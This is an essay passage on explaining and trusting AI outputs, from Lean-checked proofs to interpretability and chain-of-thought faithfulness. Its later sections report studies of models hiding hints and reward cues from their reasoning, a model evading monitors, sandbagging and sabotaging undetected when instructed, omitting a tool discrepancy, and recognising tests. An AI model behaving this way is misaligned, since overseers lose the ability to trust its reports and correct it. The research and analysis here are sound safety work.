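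Nobody has yet reported understanding the whole argument. The most detailed guide is *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026), a 265-page working draft that Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, wrote with the help of three AI systems. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from an upper bound on a weighted sum over prime powers, together with two estimates that it proves. The upper bound is the hard part. Rubinstein reduces it to thirteen further statements in classical terms and proves none of them outright, though he says which parts he takes from the Lean code. A reader can therefore see how the bound leads to the theorem, but not yet why the bound holds.

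*After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, a prominent advocate of Lean: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true."

Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a shorter version of the proof. It has about 76,000 lines, less than one two-hundredth of the original. They also made a more readable edition of 300,000 lines. Most of the 17 million lines therefore had nothing to do with why the theorem holds. In a lecture that summer, the mathematician Terence Tao argued that this kind of work deserves more credit than it gets. He wants each result to receive, in words McBurnett quotes, "its right proof rather than its first proof".

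### What the checkers establish

A proof checker can verify a proof without understanding its ideas. The author writes every definition and inference in a formal language, and a small part of the program, the kernel, accepts an inference only if a fixed set of rules allows it. Readers therefore don't have to trust the author or the much larger body of software around the kernel.

The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four things they confirmed within a day of Alpöge's release:

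- The formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where experts had examined it.
- The code compiles without errors. Dozens of people got the same result.
- The theorem that the code proves is exactly that statement. Two independent tools compared them.
- The proof is valid. Lean's kernel and several independent checkers, in different programming languages, accepted it.

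*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one of the independent checkers finished checking the full proof in under 28 minutes.

Checkers can also have bugs. Aaronson mentions past errors in Lean's kernel that allowed proofs of 0 = 1, and thinks a determined AI system could exploit such flaws. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports a short spike in newly discovered bugs in 2026, as AI models became good at finding them, although Breitner has not seen an AI agent exploit one unprompted. In response, he wrote a checker with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that it cannot accept a false proof. Aaronson also notes that no AI result with a Lean certificate has needed a retraction, while several without one have.

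Tymoczko's point still holds, since our confidence rests partly on machines having worked properly. But six programs agreed on the short version of the proof, which is better evidence than most human proofs get. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, another mathematician released a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, who had worked on the same hypothesis without AI. The draft was written by a person for other people to understand, but that doesn't make it correct. Torres (2026) writes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that readers using AI models reported problems in the draft within hours.

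Some mathematicians and philosophers would still not call Alpöge's code a proof. In Xinhua's *Acclaimed mathematician stresses human understanding of math in AI era* (2026), Peter Sarnak of Princeton calls the hypothesis "verified", because he counts a result as a theorem only if people can understand it and explain it in a lecture. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, want a definition that requires a proof to be intelligible and shareable. They value proofs because, in principle, anyone can work through one themselves instead of taking another person's word for it.

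Their definition has the awkward consequence that the Riemann hypothesis would become proved gradually as people read the code, even though the argument itself stayed the same. Teller's distinction seems better here. The argument is a proof, but mathematicians don't understand it. Knowing that the hypothesis is true is also valuable on its own. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, points out that mathematicians have proved hundreds of results that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true". All of them now hold without the "if", whether or not anyone understands Alpöge's proof.

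### The proof, the reason and the search

In these cases, it is easy to confuse the proof, the reason the theorem is true, and the search. The proof is a text that a program can check. The reason is what a mathematician who understands the theorem could tell a colleague. The search is the computation that the model and any surrounding software used to find the proof. People have both the proof and the reason for the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, but only the proof and an outline of the reason for the Riemann hypothesis.

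No one can explain the search in either case. Blanc and colleagues can say why an influential bit has to exist, but not why the model tried determinants, which approaches it abandoned, or whether it adapted an argument from its training data. A theorem usually has many proofs, so its truth can't explain why a model found one rather than another, just as Feynman's real birthplace couldn't explain why a model wrote "Queens" rather than "New York City". Aaronson doesn't know how much the startup's research software contributed and how much the model did. People who worked with the model know a little more. Alpöge spent months guiding Claude and says it "far outpaced" him near the end, but this describes who did the work without explaining how Claude did it. The model may also have written out reasoning as it went, but that text may not describe the real computation.

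None of this weakens the theorem. Srinivasa Ramanujan said that a goddess gave him formulas in dreams, and mathematicians could prove the formulas without settling where they came from. A proof checker tests only the steps of an argument, so the author's honesty, competence and methods don't affect whether it passes.

### Outputs that can't be checked this way

A few other outputs come with as good a justification. If a model factors 8,051 as 83 × 97, anyone can check the answer by multiplying. If it sorts a list, a short program can check that the result is in order and contains the same items. Checking takes little work and doesn't require knowing how the model found the answer.

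Code that passes its tests is partly like this. The tests are evidence that doesn't depend on trusting the model, but a function of two 64-bit numbers has $2^{128}$ possible inputs, and no set of tests can cover more than a tiny fraction of them. A program can also pass by handling only the tested cases. A formal proof that the code meets a specification covers every input, but developers still have to make sure that the specification describes what they want, as the Lean community had to make sure that the formal statement was really the Riemann hypothesis.

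Unlike a proof, a diagnosis depends on facts about the patient that can't be deduced from the model's text. A doctor can compare it with a scan or order another test, and sometimes that settles the matter. A forecast of a 70 percent chance of rain is harder to check because one day's weather can't show whether it was good, so we need a long record of forecasts to judge it. Whether advice is good also depends on what the person wants, and people rarely find out how the alternative would have gone.

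In cases like these, trust in the output depends largely on trust in whatever produced it. A track record helps as long as conditions stay similar. An explanation of the search could show whether the model relies on something that will fail under new conditions, which a reader of a mathematical proof never needs to know.

### Short proofs about a small network

One can also prove something about the model, so that people have grounds to trust outputs that come without a proof. Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They trained small transformers, each with one attention layer and no MLP blocks, to output the largest of a few numbers. They then looked for proofs that a network is right on at least a certain share of inputs.

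Four numbers from 0 to 63 give $64^4$ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million. A computer can prove the network's exact accuracy by running it on all of them. This method, also used for the sixteen divisions, works only because the network is tiny. With twenty numbers there would be about $10^{36}$ inputs.

A shorter proof has to use knowledge of how the network works. Gross and colleagues found that the network attends more to larger numbers and then copies whatever it attends to into the output, so a proof can treat these two parts separately. Very roughly, the proof checks whether the largest number attracts enough attention against the worst competitor, and whether the copied signal is then strong enough to make that number the output. This requires checking about 262,000 combinations of three numbers, rather than every list of four. Further facts about the weights reduce the work again.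 For example, if attention depends mostly on a single direction that tracks a number's size, the proof can analyze that direction and put a limit on the effect of everything else.

They wrote 102 proof strategies and tried them on networks trained from 151 random starting points. They measured how much understanding a proof contained by counting the network dimensions it treated as a black box. Shorter proofs left fewer dimensions unexplained, and proofs based on a more faithful understanding of the network guaranteed an accuracy closer to the true one. This gives researchers a way to compare explanations without relying on anyone's feeling of having understood, because an explanation that leaves out something important leads to a longer proof or a weaker guarantee.

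The shortest proofs gave much weaker guarantees than running every input, and Gross and colleagues traced this to what they call compounding structureless errors. Replacing part of the network with a simple description leaves a remainder that looks like random noise, and a proof has to allow for the worst that noise could do. Suppose there are 100 leftover terms, each at most 0.01 in size. If their signs are random, they typically add up to about 0.1, but without information about the signs, a proof has to allow for a total of 1. If the right answer leads by only 0.5, the proof fails even though the network almost always answers correctly. Each extra layer adds more of these terms, so the problem should get worse in larger models.

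Chun Hei Yip, Agrawal and colleagues later applied the approach to networks that add by the Pizza method. They found that the MLP neurons together approximate an integral, with each neuron contributing roughly the area of one rectangle under a curve. This let them bound the layer's output without examining every neuron on every input. The result is progress on a part of transformers that the first study left out, but the networks still perform only a single known task.

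### Explanations that fall short of proof

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that Paul Christiano founded, responds to the noise problem by giving up certainty. In *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022), Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu study what they call heuristic arguments, which estimate a quantity by assuming its parts are unrelated until somebody points out a connection, and then revising the estimate. This method treats terms with no known pattern as cancelling on average, as they usually do in practice, instead of adding up to the worst case.

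Twin primes, which are pairs such as 11 and 13 that differ by two, show how this works. If $x$ and $x+2$ were each prime with probability about $1/\ln x$, independently, there would be about 6,250 pairs below a million. But the two numbers aren't independent, because if $x$ is odd, so is $x+2$. Accounting for this doubles the estimate to about 12,500. Doing the same for divisibility by 3 lowers it to about 9,400, and for 5 to about 8,800. Including every prime brings it to about 8,250, compared with the true number of 8,169.

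Mathematicians haven't proved that there are infinitely many twin primes, but a heuristic argument seems to explain the approximate number below a million. The Alignment Research Center wants explanations of neural networks to have the same form. Suppose that two neurons each fire on one input in a thousand. Without further information, we would estimate that both fire on one input in a million. If they fire together far more often, an argument that both respond to the same feature would explain this by raising the estimate to the observed rate. Likewise, an explanation of a model's accuracy would be an argument about its weights that brings the estimated accuracy up to the observed accuracy.

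In the same example, the first correction was valid but made the estimate worse, moving it from about 1,900 too low to about 4,300 too high. Someone could therefore mislead by choosing which valid arguments to present. This can't happen with proofs, because no selection of valid proofs establishes anything false. Christiano and colleagues looked for an estimator that would handle arguments sensibly whatever their order and selection, but did not find one that met all their requirements.

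The programme also assumes that there is an explanation to find. Neyman stated a precise version of this assumption in *A Computational No-Coincidence Principle* (2025), as a conjecture that nobody has proved. Neyman conjectured that if a circuit has a certain property that would be astonishing in a random circuit, there is a fairly short explanation that a fixed program can use to tell the circuit apart from nearly all random ones. The explanation doesn't have to be a proof. Lange similarly thought that when 37 divides all sixteen calculator numbers, there ought to be a reason.

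By late 2025 the centre had adopted a more concrete goal. Researchers usually estimate how often a network does something by running it on random inputs and counting. The centre wants a method that instead uses the weights and an explanation, and is at least as accurate for the same amount of computing. Such a method would be most useful for behaviour so rare that sampling would probably miss it. In January 2026 the centre released AlgZoo, a collection of networks trained on simple algorithmic tasks, as a challenge to interpretability researchers. The largest network has fewer than 1,500 weights, and the centre's researchers had not explained all the networks.

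## Whether a model's account of its own reasoning explains its answer

Users can ask a language model why it gave an answer, just as they would ask a person. The reply explains the answer if it identifies what produced the answer, and justifies it if it gives good grounds for accepting it. A reply can justify an answer while being wrong about the cause. Psychologists noticed long ago that people often give a justification when asked for a cause.

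### The reasons people give

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements and choices. In a shop, they asked passers-by which of four identical pairs of stockings was the best. 40 percent chose the pair on the far right and only 12 percent the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had affected their choice when the researchers suggested it.

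Much of their evidence came from other people's experiments. In one, students wrote essays against their own opinions. Those who believed they had freely chosen to do this moved towards the position they had argued. When the experimenters asked these students what they had thought a week earlier, they reported their new opinion. Since they were unaware that their opinion had changed, they could hardly have known the cause.

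Nisbett and Wilson thought that when people explain why they made a choice, they rely on everyday theories of cause and effect. They report something as a cause if it seems plausible, and otherwise leave it out. Their reports are sometimes right, because the real cause is sometimes the obvious one. This makes the view hard to test, since an accurate report doesn't show that the person observed their own reasoning.

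Critics replied that Nisbett and Wilson had never defined the processes in question, and that some of the supporting studies used unsuitable statistics. In *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) called the article's legacy mixed, because it was perhaps the most cited in recent consciousness studies but no experimental programme had continued it. They offered a programme in which a participant picks the more attractive of two photographed faces, and the experimenter secretly swaps the photographs and asks for the reasons behind the choice. Many participants don't notice the swap and explain a choice they never made. Johansson and colleagues found very few differences between these explanations and the ones people gave for their real choices.

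### How a model adds 36 and 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The attribution graph showed parallel paths. One path added rough values, something near 36 and something near 60, to get a sum in the low nineties. Another used only the last digits, with features that respond to adding a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9, and these favoured answers ending in 5. Later features combined the two results into 95.

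This method involves no carrying. Any ten consecutive whole numbers include exactly one that ends in 5, so if the rough path narrows the sum to between 88 and 97, the only possible answer ending in 5 is 95. The estimate only has to be right to within about five, and it supplies the tens digit that a person would get by carrying.

When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. This is a sound method that is taught in school. The reply is a good justification because a reader can follow the steps and confirm that the answer is 95.

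The model's account of carrying a 1 fails as a causal explanation. When the researchers replaced the features for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" with features for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", the last digit of the answer changed to match, so the features on that path were causes of the answer. The attribution graph contained nothing that behaved like a carried 1. Such graphs leave out part of the computation, so a weak carrying mechanism could exist elsewhere, but the paths the researchers found are enough to produce the answer without one.

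The two accounts also imply different mistakes. Someone who forgets to carry gets 85, but a model that relies on a rough estimate might just as easily answer 105, because the estimate can be off in either direction. A user who believed the model's reply would look for the wrong kind of error.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the reply was wrong because the model learned to explain addition from people's written explanations, but had no text to show it how to add inside the network and had to develop its own method. Nisbett and Wilson's account fits this well, since the reply matches the standard theory of how people add and shows no sign of depending on what the network did.

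Other models also seem to add without carrying digits. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized language models represent numbers along a helix, a curve shaped like a spring. They propose that the models add by rotation, much as the small network did with its Clock method. Distance along a helix can record a number's size, while the angle records something that repeats, such as its last digit. Their account and the parallel-paths account may therefore describe similar mechanisms in different terms.

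### Hints the reasoning leaves out

The reply about carrying came after the answer, so it couldn't have influenced the answer. A chain of thought, by contrast, is reasoning text that a language model writes before its answer. The model processes this text as it produces each later token, so the text is at least a possible cause of the answer. Many recent models write thousands of words of reasoning, and people are tempted to read it as a transcript of the computation.

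Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave models multiple-choice questions twice, once as they stood and once with a hint that pointed to one option. Some hints were innocent, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured option A. Others told the model that it had gained unauthorised access to the answer. The researchers kept the cases in which the model switched to the hinted option, and counted how many chains of thought mentioned using the hint:

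$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\text{switches to the hinted option that mention the hint}}{\text{all switches to the hinted option}}$$

Adding the hint is an intervention on the prompt, so a switch to the hinted answer is evidence that the hint mattered. A single switch isn't conclusive, because models pick tokens partly at random and sometimes change their answers anyway. Chen and colleagues used switches to answers other than the hinted one to estimate how often this happened, and adjusted the scores for it.

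| Model | Mentions the hint, all types | Mentions the hint, unauthorised access |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25% | 41% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 39% | 19% |

The chains that left out the hint were longer on average than the ones that mentioned it, and some argued elaborately for the hinted option. Both models also mentioned hints less often on harder questions. Training Claude 3.7 Sonnet further to get right answers raised its scores for mentioning hints at first, but they levelled off at 28 percent on one set of questions and 20 percent on another.

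In another experiment, the researchers trained models in settings where a planted cue pointed to a wrong answer that earned a reward. The models learned to follow the cue more than 99 percent of the time, but in most settings their reasoning mentioned it in under 2 percent of cases, so someone who read only the reasoning would almost never have learned why the answers were wrong.

Even if a chain of thought omits the hint, the reasons it gives may also have contributed to the answer. But the experiment tests for a contrastive explanation of why the model chose this option rather than the one it chose without the hint. Most of the chains gave a wrong explanation of that or none.

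### When the answer needs the text

Following a hint is easy, though. The network can do it while producing a single token, so the hint doesn't have to appear in the text. Harder tasks may be different because of how transformers work.

In a standard transformer, information never moves back down the layers, even when attention carries it to a later position. The one thing that returns to the bottom layer is the token the model has just chosen. With $L$ layers, then, the network can perform about $L$ steps in a row before it writes anything. After writing $n$ tokens, the longest possible chain of steps is about

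$$(n + 1) \times L.$$

Suppose a calculation has 1,000 steps, each of which needs the result of the one before, and there is no shortcut. A model with 60 layers can't complete it without writing text that carries some of the intermediate results, and changing that text would change the answer.

*When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes reasoning text that rationalises an answer from text that is part of the computation. When Emmons and colleagues made hints so complicated that models had to work through them in writing, the models nearly always revealed that they were using the hints. The low scores that Chen and colleagues measured may therefore not generalise to tasks that require long reasoning.

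This is a strong argument, but it shows only that the text has to carry intermediate results, which may be in a form people can't read. The text can also leave out influences that take little computation. For example, a tendency to agree with the user could affect every line of a long analysis without appearing in any of them. The argument also leaves unexplained why the model wrote each step rather than another.

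A model can also write out a correct calculation and then give an answer that the calculation did not produce. During tests of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's researchers found a problem on which the model's written calculations kept giving 24, the right answer, while it kept answering 48. They suspected that it had memorised wrong answers to similar problems.

The obvious way to test whether an answer depends on a model's written reasoning is to edit the reasoning. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut chains of thought short or inserted mistakes into them, and found that models relied on the text heavily for some tasks and hardly at all for others. A single figure for the faithfulness of written reasoning would therefore not be very informative.

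### More work before the first word

The argument also gets weaker as models do more computation between tokens. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 solves more problems without writing out its reasoning than earlier models did. According to the news site Forkast, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses recurrent depth, a design that sends information through some layers repeatedly. If so, it can take more steps in a row between tokens than it has layers, and fewer tasks require it to write out its reasoning.

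OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra states that the model is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning roughly that it is harder to detect what Astra is doing by reading its reasoning. Astra is less likely to put incriminating information in its chain of thought and is better at controlling what the chain contains when asked to. Forkast reports that Sol scored 16.1 percent and Astra 60.9 percent on a test of this control. When OpenAI's researchers told Astra to evade their monitors, it could underperform on purpose without being detected, and it sometimes completed sabotage tasks undetected.

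OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides its reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and thinks the risk of evasion may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning. This is consistent with the argument about depth. But The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the company as finding lower monitorability "across most output token lengths", so the decline isn't limited to short answers. Both claims could be true, because a long output can contain a decision that needed very little reasoning.

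OpenAI's other tests suggest that Astra behaves better than Sol overall, and most of the worrying results came from telling Astra to evade detection. But some of the reassuring measurements depend on what the model writes in its chain of thought. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how often the model reasons about how it will be graded, but counts only the cases where this reasoning appears in the chain of thought. If a model writes down less of what influences it, that count can fall even if the influence hasn't changed.

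### Translating activations into text

Researchers can also try to put a model's activations into words instead of relying on the model's own account. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) introduced a way to do this. Nobody has correct translations to train on, and according to Anthropic's summary of the work, researchers can't check a description directly because they don't know what the activation encodes. They can check whether the description contains enough information to rebuild the activation, so they train for that.

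A natural language autoencoder works as follows:

1. The target model reads some text, and the researchers save its activation $h$ at one position in one layer, usually about two-thirds of the way up.
2. A copy of the model, the verbaliser, receives a fixed prompt asking it to describe an activation. One token in the prompt is a placeholder, and the software substitutes $h$ for the list of numbers that normally represents that token. The verbaliser then writes a description $z$ of a few hundred words at most.
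3. Another copy, the reconstructor, reads only the description and outputs its best guess at the activation, $\hat{h}$.
4. Training adjusts both copies to reduce the average squared distance between the original and the guess,

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2.$$

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, in which it writes several descriptions of the same activation and becomes more likely to write the kind that led to a smaller error.

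The researchers score the result by the fraction of variance explained,

$$1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2},$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. Always guessing the average would score 0 and a perfect reconstruction would score 1. Their autoencoders reached between 0.6 and 0.8. At 0.7, the squared error is 30 percent of what it would be for someone who guessed the average every time.

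### Why a good reconstruction can come from a false description

The training doesn't reward descriptions for being true or even readable, so the verbaliser and the reconstructor could develop a private code. In early experiments, some verbalisers did drift into garbled text while the reconstruction kept improving. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore start by training both copies on another Claude model's speculative summaries of what a language model would be processing at that point. This keeps the descriptions readable, but it also builds in that model's assumptions about what they should contain.

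The verbaliser could also quote the original text. Because the reconstructor is a truncated copy of the target model, it could approximate the activation by processing the same words, and the description would then contain no information about how the model processed them. The length limit prevents the verbaliser from copying long texts in full, but the descriptions do sometimes quote phrases.

The most common failure is a false detail that fits the topic of the input. For a passage on Korean historical records, a description named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. This probably still helped the reconstructor, because an activation for one text about the Joseon dynasty resembles an activation for another. Descriptions contain false claims about the input at a substantial rate, which stayed about the same throughout training even as reconstruction improved.

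Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the descriptions contained a private code by paraphrasing them, shuffling their points or translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information must be in the ordinary meaning. When they deleted claims one at a time, removing true claims worsened reconstruction more on average than removing false ones, but the difference was too noisy to tell whether an individual claim was true. Two rules of thumb worked better. Claims about the general theme were more often true than specific details, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring positions were more often true than claims that appeared once.

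These checks concern claims about the input, which anyone can compare with the text. To test claims about what the model is doing, the researchers had to intervene. They edited a description, ran the original and edited versions through the reconstructor, and took the difference between the results. They then steered the model by adding a multiple of this difference to its activation.

When Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the description of its activation at the end of that line already mentioned "rabbit". Changing the rabbit to a mouse in the description made the model end the couplet with "mouse" or "house" in about half of the attempts. This might only show that adding the word "mouse" to an activation makes the model more likely to write it.

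Another test avoids that problem. The researchers told the model in its instructions that even numbers earned a reward, then asked it for a random odd number. It nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, although the descriptions did. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in a description and pushed the activation accordingly, the model gave odd numbers much more often than after a push in a random direction. The edit didn't specify which type of number to write, so the description had apparently captured something that influenced the choice. The behaviour is fragile, however, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

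### The tool that returned 492

In one test, a user gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491 and asked it to use a code tool. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. Someone who read only the reply would assume the number came from the tool.

The natural language autoencoder suggested that the model had already worked out 491 while reading the question. An attribution graph supported this. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active in the text of the problem, and they influenced the final answer more than features for the tool's 492 did. Two methods with different weaknesses gave the same origin for the number.

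The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the position where the model wrote 491. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took this to mean that the model was registering the mismatch and hadn't planned to mislead anyone. The timing supports their interpretation, but the evidence for it is weaker because no intervention tested it.

The same method can pick up influences that a model doesn't mention. The researchers looked for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 treated a situation as a test. They sampled 50 positions from each transcript and flagged the transcript if any of the 50 descriptions contained such a sign. They flagged two of 50 transcripts of real coding work, and both were conversations about designing tests. They flagged more than 5 percent of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never wrote that it might be in a test. Rewriting the evaluations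 to look more realistic tended to lower the rate, as expected if the descriptions track what the model represents.

Anthropic now uses internal readouts in its published assessments. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a pseudonymous essay, discusses the assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43 percent of audit transcripts, the readouts connected a belief about being in a test with a concrete choice by the model, compared with 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic doesn't report in which direction the belief changed the model's behaviour, or by how much. The objection is fair because a readout, like a probe, doesn't show what effect the information had.

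Natural language autoencoders also can't describe a model's method. They describe what an activation contains at one point, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say the autoencoders give no insight into the algorithms a model carries out. When a model adds 36 and 59, a description might mention 95 or the digit 5, but it wouldn't show the two paths that lead to the answer.

### Whether models can observe their own states

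The verbaliser begins as a copy of the target model and needs special training before it can describe activations sensibly. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Jack Lindsey, 2025) tests whether ordinary models can do something similar without that training. Lindsey found a direction in the activations for a concept such as "bread" or "text in capital letters". He then told the model that he might inject a thought into its activations, added the direction during an unrelated conversation, and asked whether the model noticed anything.

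A report counted as a success only if the model noticed an injection and named the concept. The model also had to say it noticed something before the concept had affected its writing, since otherwise it could have inferred the injection from its own words. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models, succeeded about 20 percent of the time at the most favourable injection strength and layer. Weaker injections went unnoticed, and stronger ones made the output incoherent. In 100 trials without an injection, the model never claimed to detect one.

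Twenty percent is far too low for anyone to rely on a model's reports about itself. Still, Nisbett and Wilson's theory does not easily explain it, because nothing in the conversation made one concept more plausible than another. At least some of the reports must have depended on the activations.

In a related experiment, Lindsey inserted an unrelated word into the model's reply, then asked whether it had meant to write that word. The model usually called it an accident. When he also injected the matching concept into the model's activations from before the word appeared, the model more often accepted the word as intended and made up a reason for it. Johansson's participants did the same with the swapped photographs. In the model's case, the researcher can see that the report depended partly on an internal state, though one he had planted.

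Models can sometimes report accurately on what drives their decisions. Plunkett and colleagues (2025) trained models to choose things like flats and holidays using randomly generated weightings of features such as natural light and quiet surroundings. The models then described these weightings fairly well, although they couldn't have worked them out from common sense. Further training in giving such reports made the reports more accurate, including for weightings the training hadn't covered.

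In these successes, models reported the content of a state or how much something counted in a decision. Nobody has shown that a model can report the steps of a computation like the one for 36 + 59. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 is unusually sceptical of its self-reports and repeatedly asks researchers to check them against its internal states. It may do so because it has some access to how unreliable the reports are, or only because people discuss the problem in its training text.

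## Acting without a full explanation in medicine

People still have to decide whether to act on a model's answer when neither researchers nor the model's own output can fully explain it. Doctors have made similar decisions about drugs for well over a century. In a 2019 essay in the *Hastings Center Report*, the philosopher Alex John London argued that it is a mistake to insist that medical AI be explainable, because medicine relies on treatments that nobody can explain.

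### London's argument

London thinks doctors can't meet the standard of explanation that people naturally expect of experts. Structural engineers can explain why a bridge will stand because they know nearly all the relevant causes. Doctors often know from trials or experience that a treatment works without knowing how, and their theories about how treatments work have often been wrong. For decades surgeons treated breast cancer with radical mastectomy, on the theory that removing as much tissue as possible would stop the cancer returning. Trials eventually showed that the theory was false. He adds that a doctor's judgement about a patient is also opaque, because it rests on associations that other people can't inspect.

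London argues that hospitals should demand evidence that a system is accurate at a specific task, including trials that compare it with current practice and measure patient outcomes. He calls a blanket preference for simpler models "simply a lethal prejudice". If a hospital rejects the more accurate of two systems because nobody can follow its reasoning, some patients will get an avoidable wrong diagnosis.

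Defenders of explainable AI often cite a network that predicted deaths from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than others. The prediction was accurate, but only because hospitals sent those patients straight to intensive care. Rich Caruana and his colleagues preferred a less accurate model that they could read and correct. London replies that the network wasn't biased, because it correctly predicted who would die under the usual care. He argues that the mistake would be to use that prediction to decide who needs care.

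He is right about what the prediction meant. But researchers noticed the problem because another model trained on the same data used readable rules, and one of those rules linked asthma to lower risk. Testing the network's accuracy on past patients would not have revealed the problem. Reading a model can therefore help people find out what its predictions mean, even if it doesn't make them more accurate.

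### Three drugs that worked before anyone knew how

London's examples are aspirin and lithium. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899. In 1971 the pharmacologist John Vane showed that it stops the body from making prostaglandins, substances that contribute to pain, fever and inflammation. Biochemists then found that aspirin attaches a small chemical group to an enzyme called cyclooxygenase, blocking the channel that leads to the enzyme's active site. London says doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. The period was 72 years, or about 95 if we count from the 1870s, when doctors started using closely related drugs for rheumatic fever.

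The Australian psychiatrist John Cade reported in 1949 that lithium calmed patients with mania. He had tried it on people after seeing it calm guinea pigs, though he had probably given the animals a toxic dose. Lithium is still a standard treatment for bipolar disorder. It inhibits several enzymes, and researchers have proposed at least two of them as the explanation, but nobody has established which of its effects stabilises mood.

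General anaesthetics are an older case. William Morton, a dentist, publicly demonstrated ether in Boston in 1846. Around 1900, Hans Meyer and Charles Overton independently found that the better an anaesthetic dissolves in olive oil, the stronger it is. This suggested that anaesthetics act on the fatty membranes of nerve cells, an idea that dominated research for most of a century. In 1984, Nicholas Franks and William Lieb showed that anaesthetics also inhibit a protein when no membrane is present. Propofol, a common anaesthetic, strengthens receptors through which nerve cells inhibit each other, and changing a single amino acid in one such receptor makes mice much harder to anaesthetise with propofol. Ketamine works mainly on different receptors. It is still unclear how any of these effects leads to a loss of consciousness.

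The history supports London's point. *Black-box assisted medical decisions* argues that physicians should avoid straightforward uses of black-box AI, but calls his point the best objection to its own view. However, what scientists don't know differs across the three cases. They know a great deal about how aspirin works, have candidate explanations for lithium, and know the first steps but not the last for anaesthetics. Anyone could also see ether's effect within minutes, so surgeons knew right away when it had failed, whereas a hospital that relies on a wrong diagnosis from an AI system may not find out for months.

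### Drugs that did what the theory required

People who survive a heart attack often have extra heartbeats, and those who have many are more likely to die suddenly. In the 1970s and 1980s doctors therefore prescribed drugs that suppress these beats. According to the *JCS/JHRS 2020 Guideline on Pharmacotherapy of Cardiac Arrhythmias*, they did so without verified evidence that the drugs prevented sudden deaths.

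The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested the practice. Its investigators recruited heart attack survivors who had at least six extra beats an hour and few or no symptoms. They first gave each patient one or more of three drugs to find one that suppressed the extra beats. Of the 2,309 patients recruited by March 1989, 1,727 had responded to a drug and been randomly assigned to either that drug or a placebo. The trial therefore compared only patients in whom a drug had done what the theory required.

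The investigators stopped giving two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, after patients had taken them for an average of ten months. *Preliminary report* (1989) recorded 56 deaths among 730 patients on these drugs (7.7 percent) and 22 among 725 on placebo (3.0 percent). NEJM Journal Watch gives the final count as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo, or about one extra death for every 21 people treated.

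The extra beats resembled the falling barometer. They predicted death, but that didn't mean suppressing them would prevent it. The drugs also seem to have affected survival by another route, which would break one of Woodward's conditions for an intervention. *Have the Findings from Clinical Risk Prediction and Trials Any Key Messages*, a review for drug-safety researchers, mentions a possible mechanism. The drugs slow the electrical signal that makes the heart contract, and the slowed signal may be more likely to circle back and set off another contraction. The review also describes a later trial of d-sotalol, which acts on a different part of the heart's electrical system. That trial also ended early, with death rates of 5.0 percent on the drug and 3.1 percent on placebo.

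A useful drug can also look dangerous in theory. Amiodarone often lengthens an interval on the heart trace. Doctors treat this lengthening as a warning of a dangerous arrhythmia, but amiodarone rarely causes that arrhythmia. The review suggests that modern safety screening might have kept the drug off the market.

AI researchers could repeat the mistake made with the extra heartbeats. Suppose they find a direction in a model's activations that is strong when the model gives deceptive answers. If they suppress that direction and report only that its activation has fallen, their evidence is like what doctors had before the trial, when they knew that the drugs reduced the extra heartbeats. To find out whether the model deceives less often, the researchers also need to count its deceptive answers.

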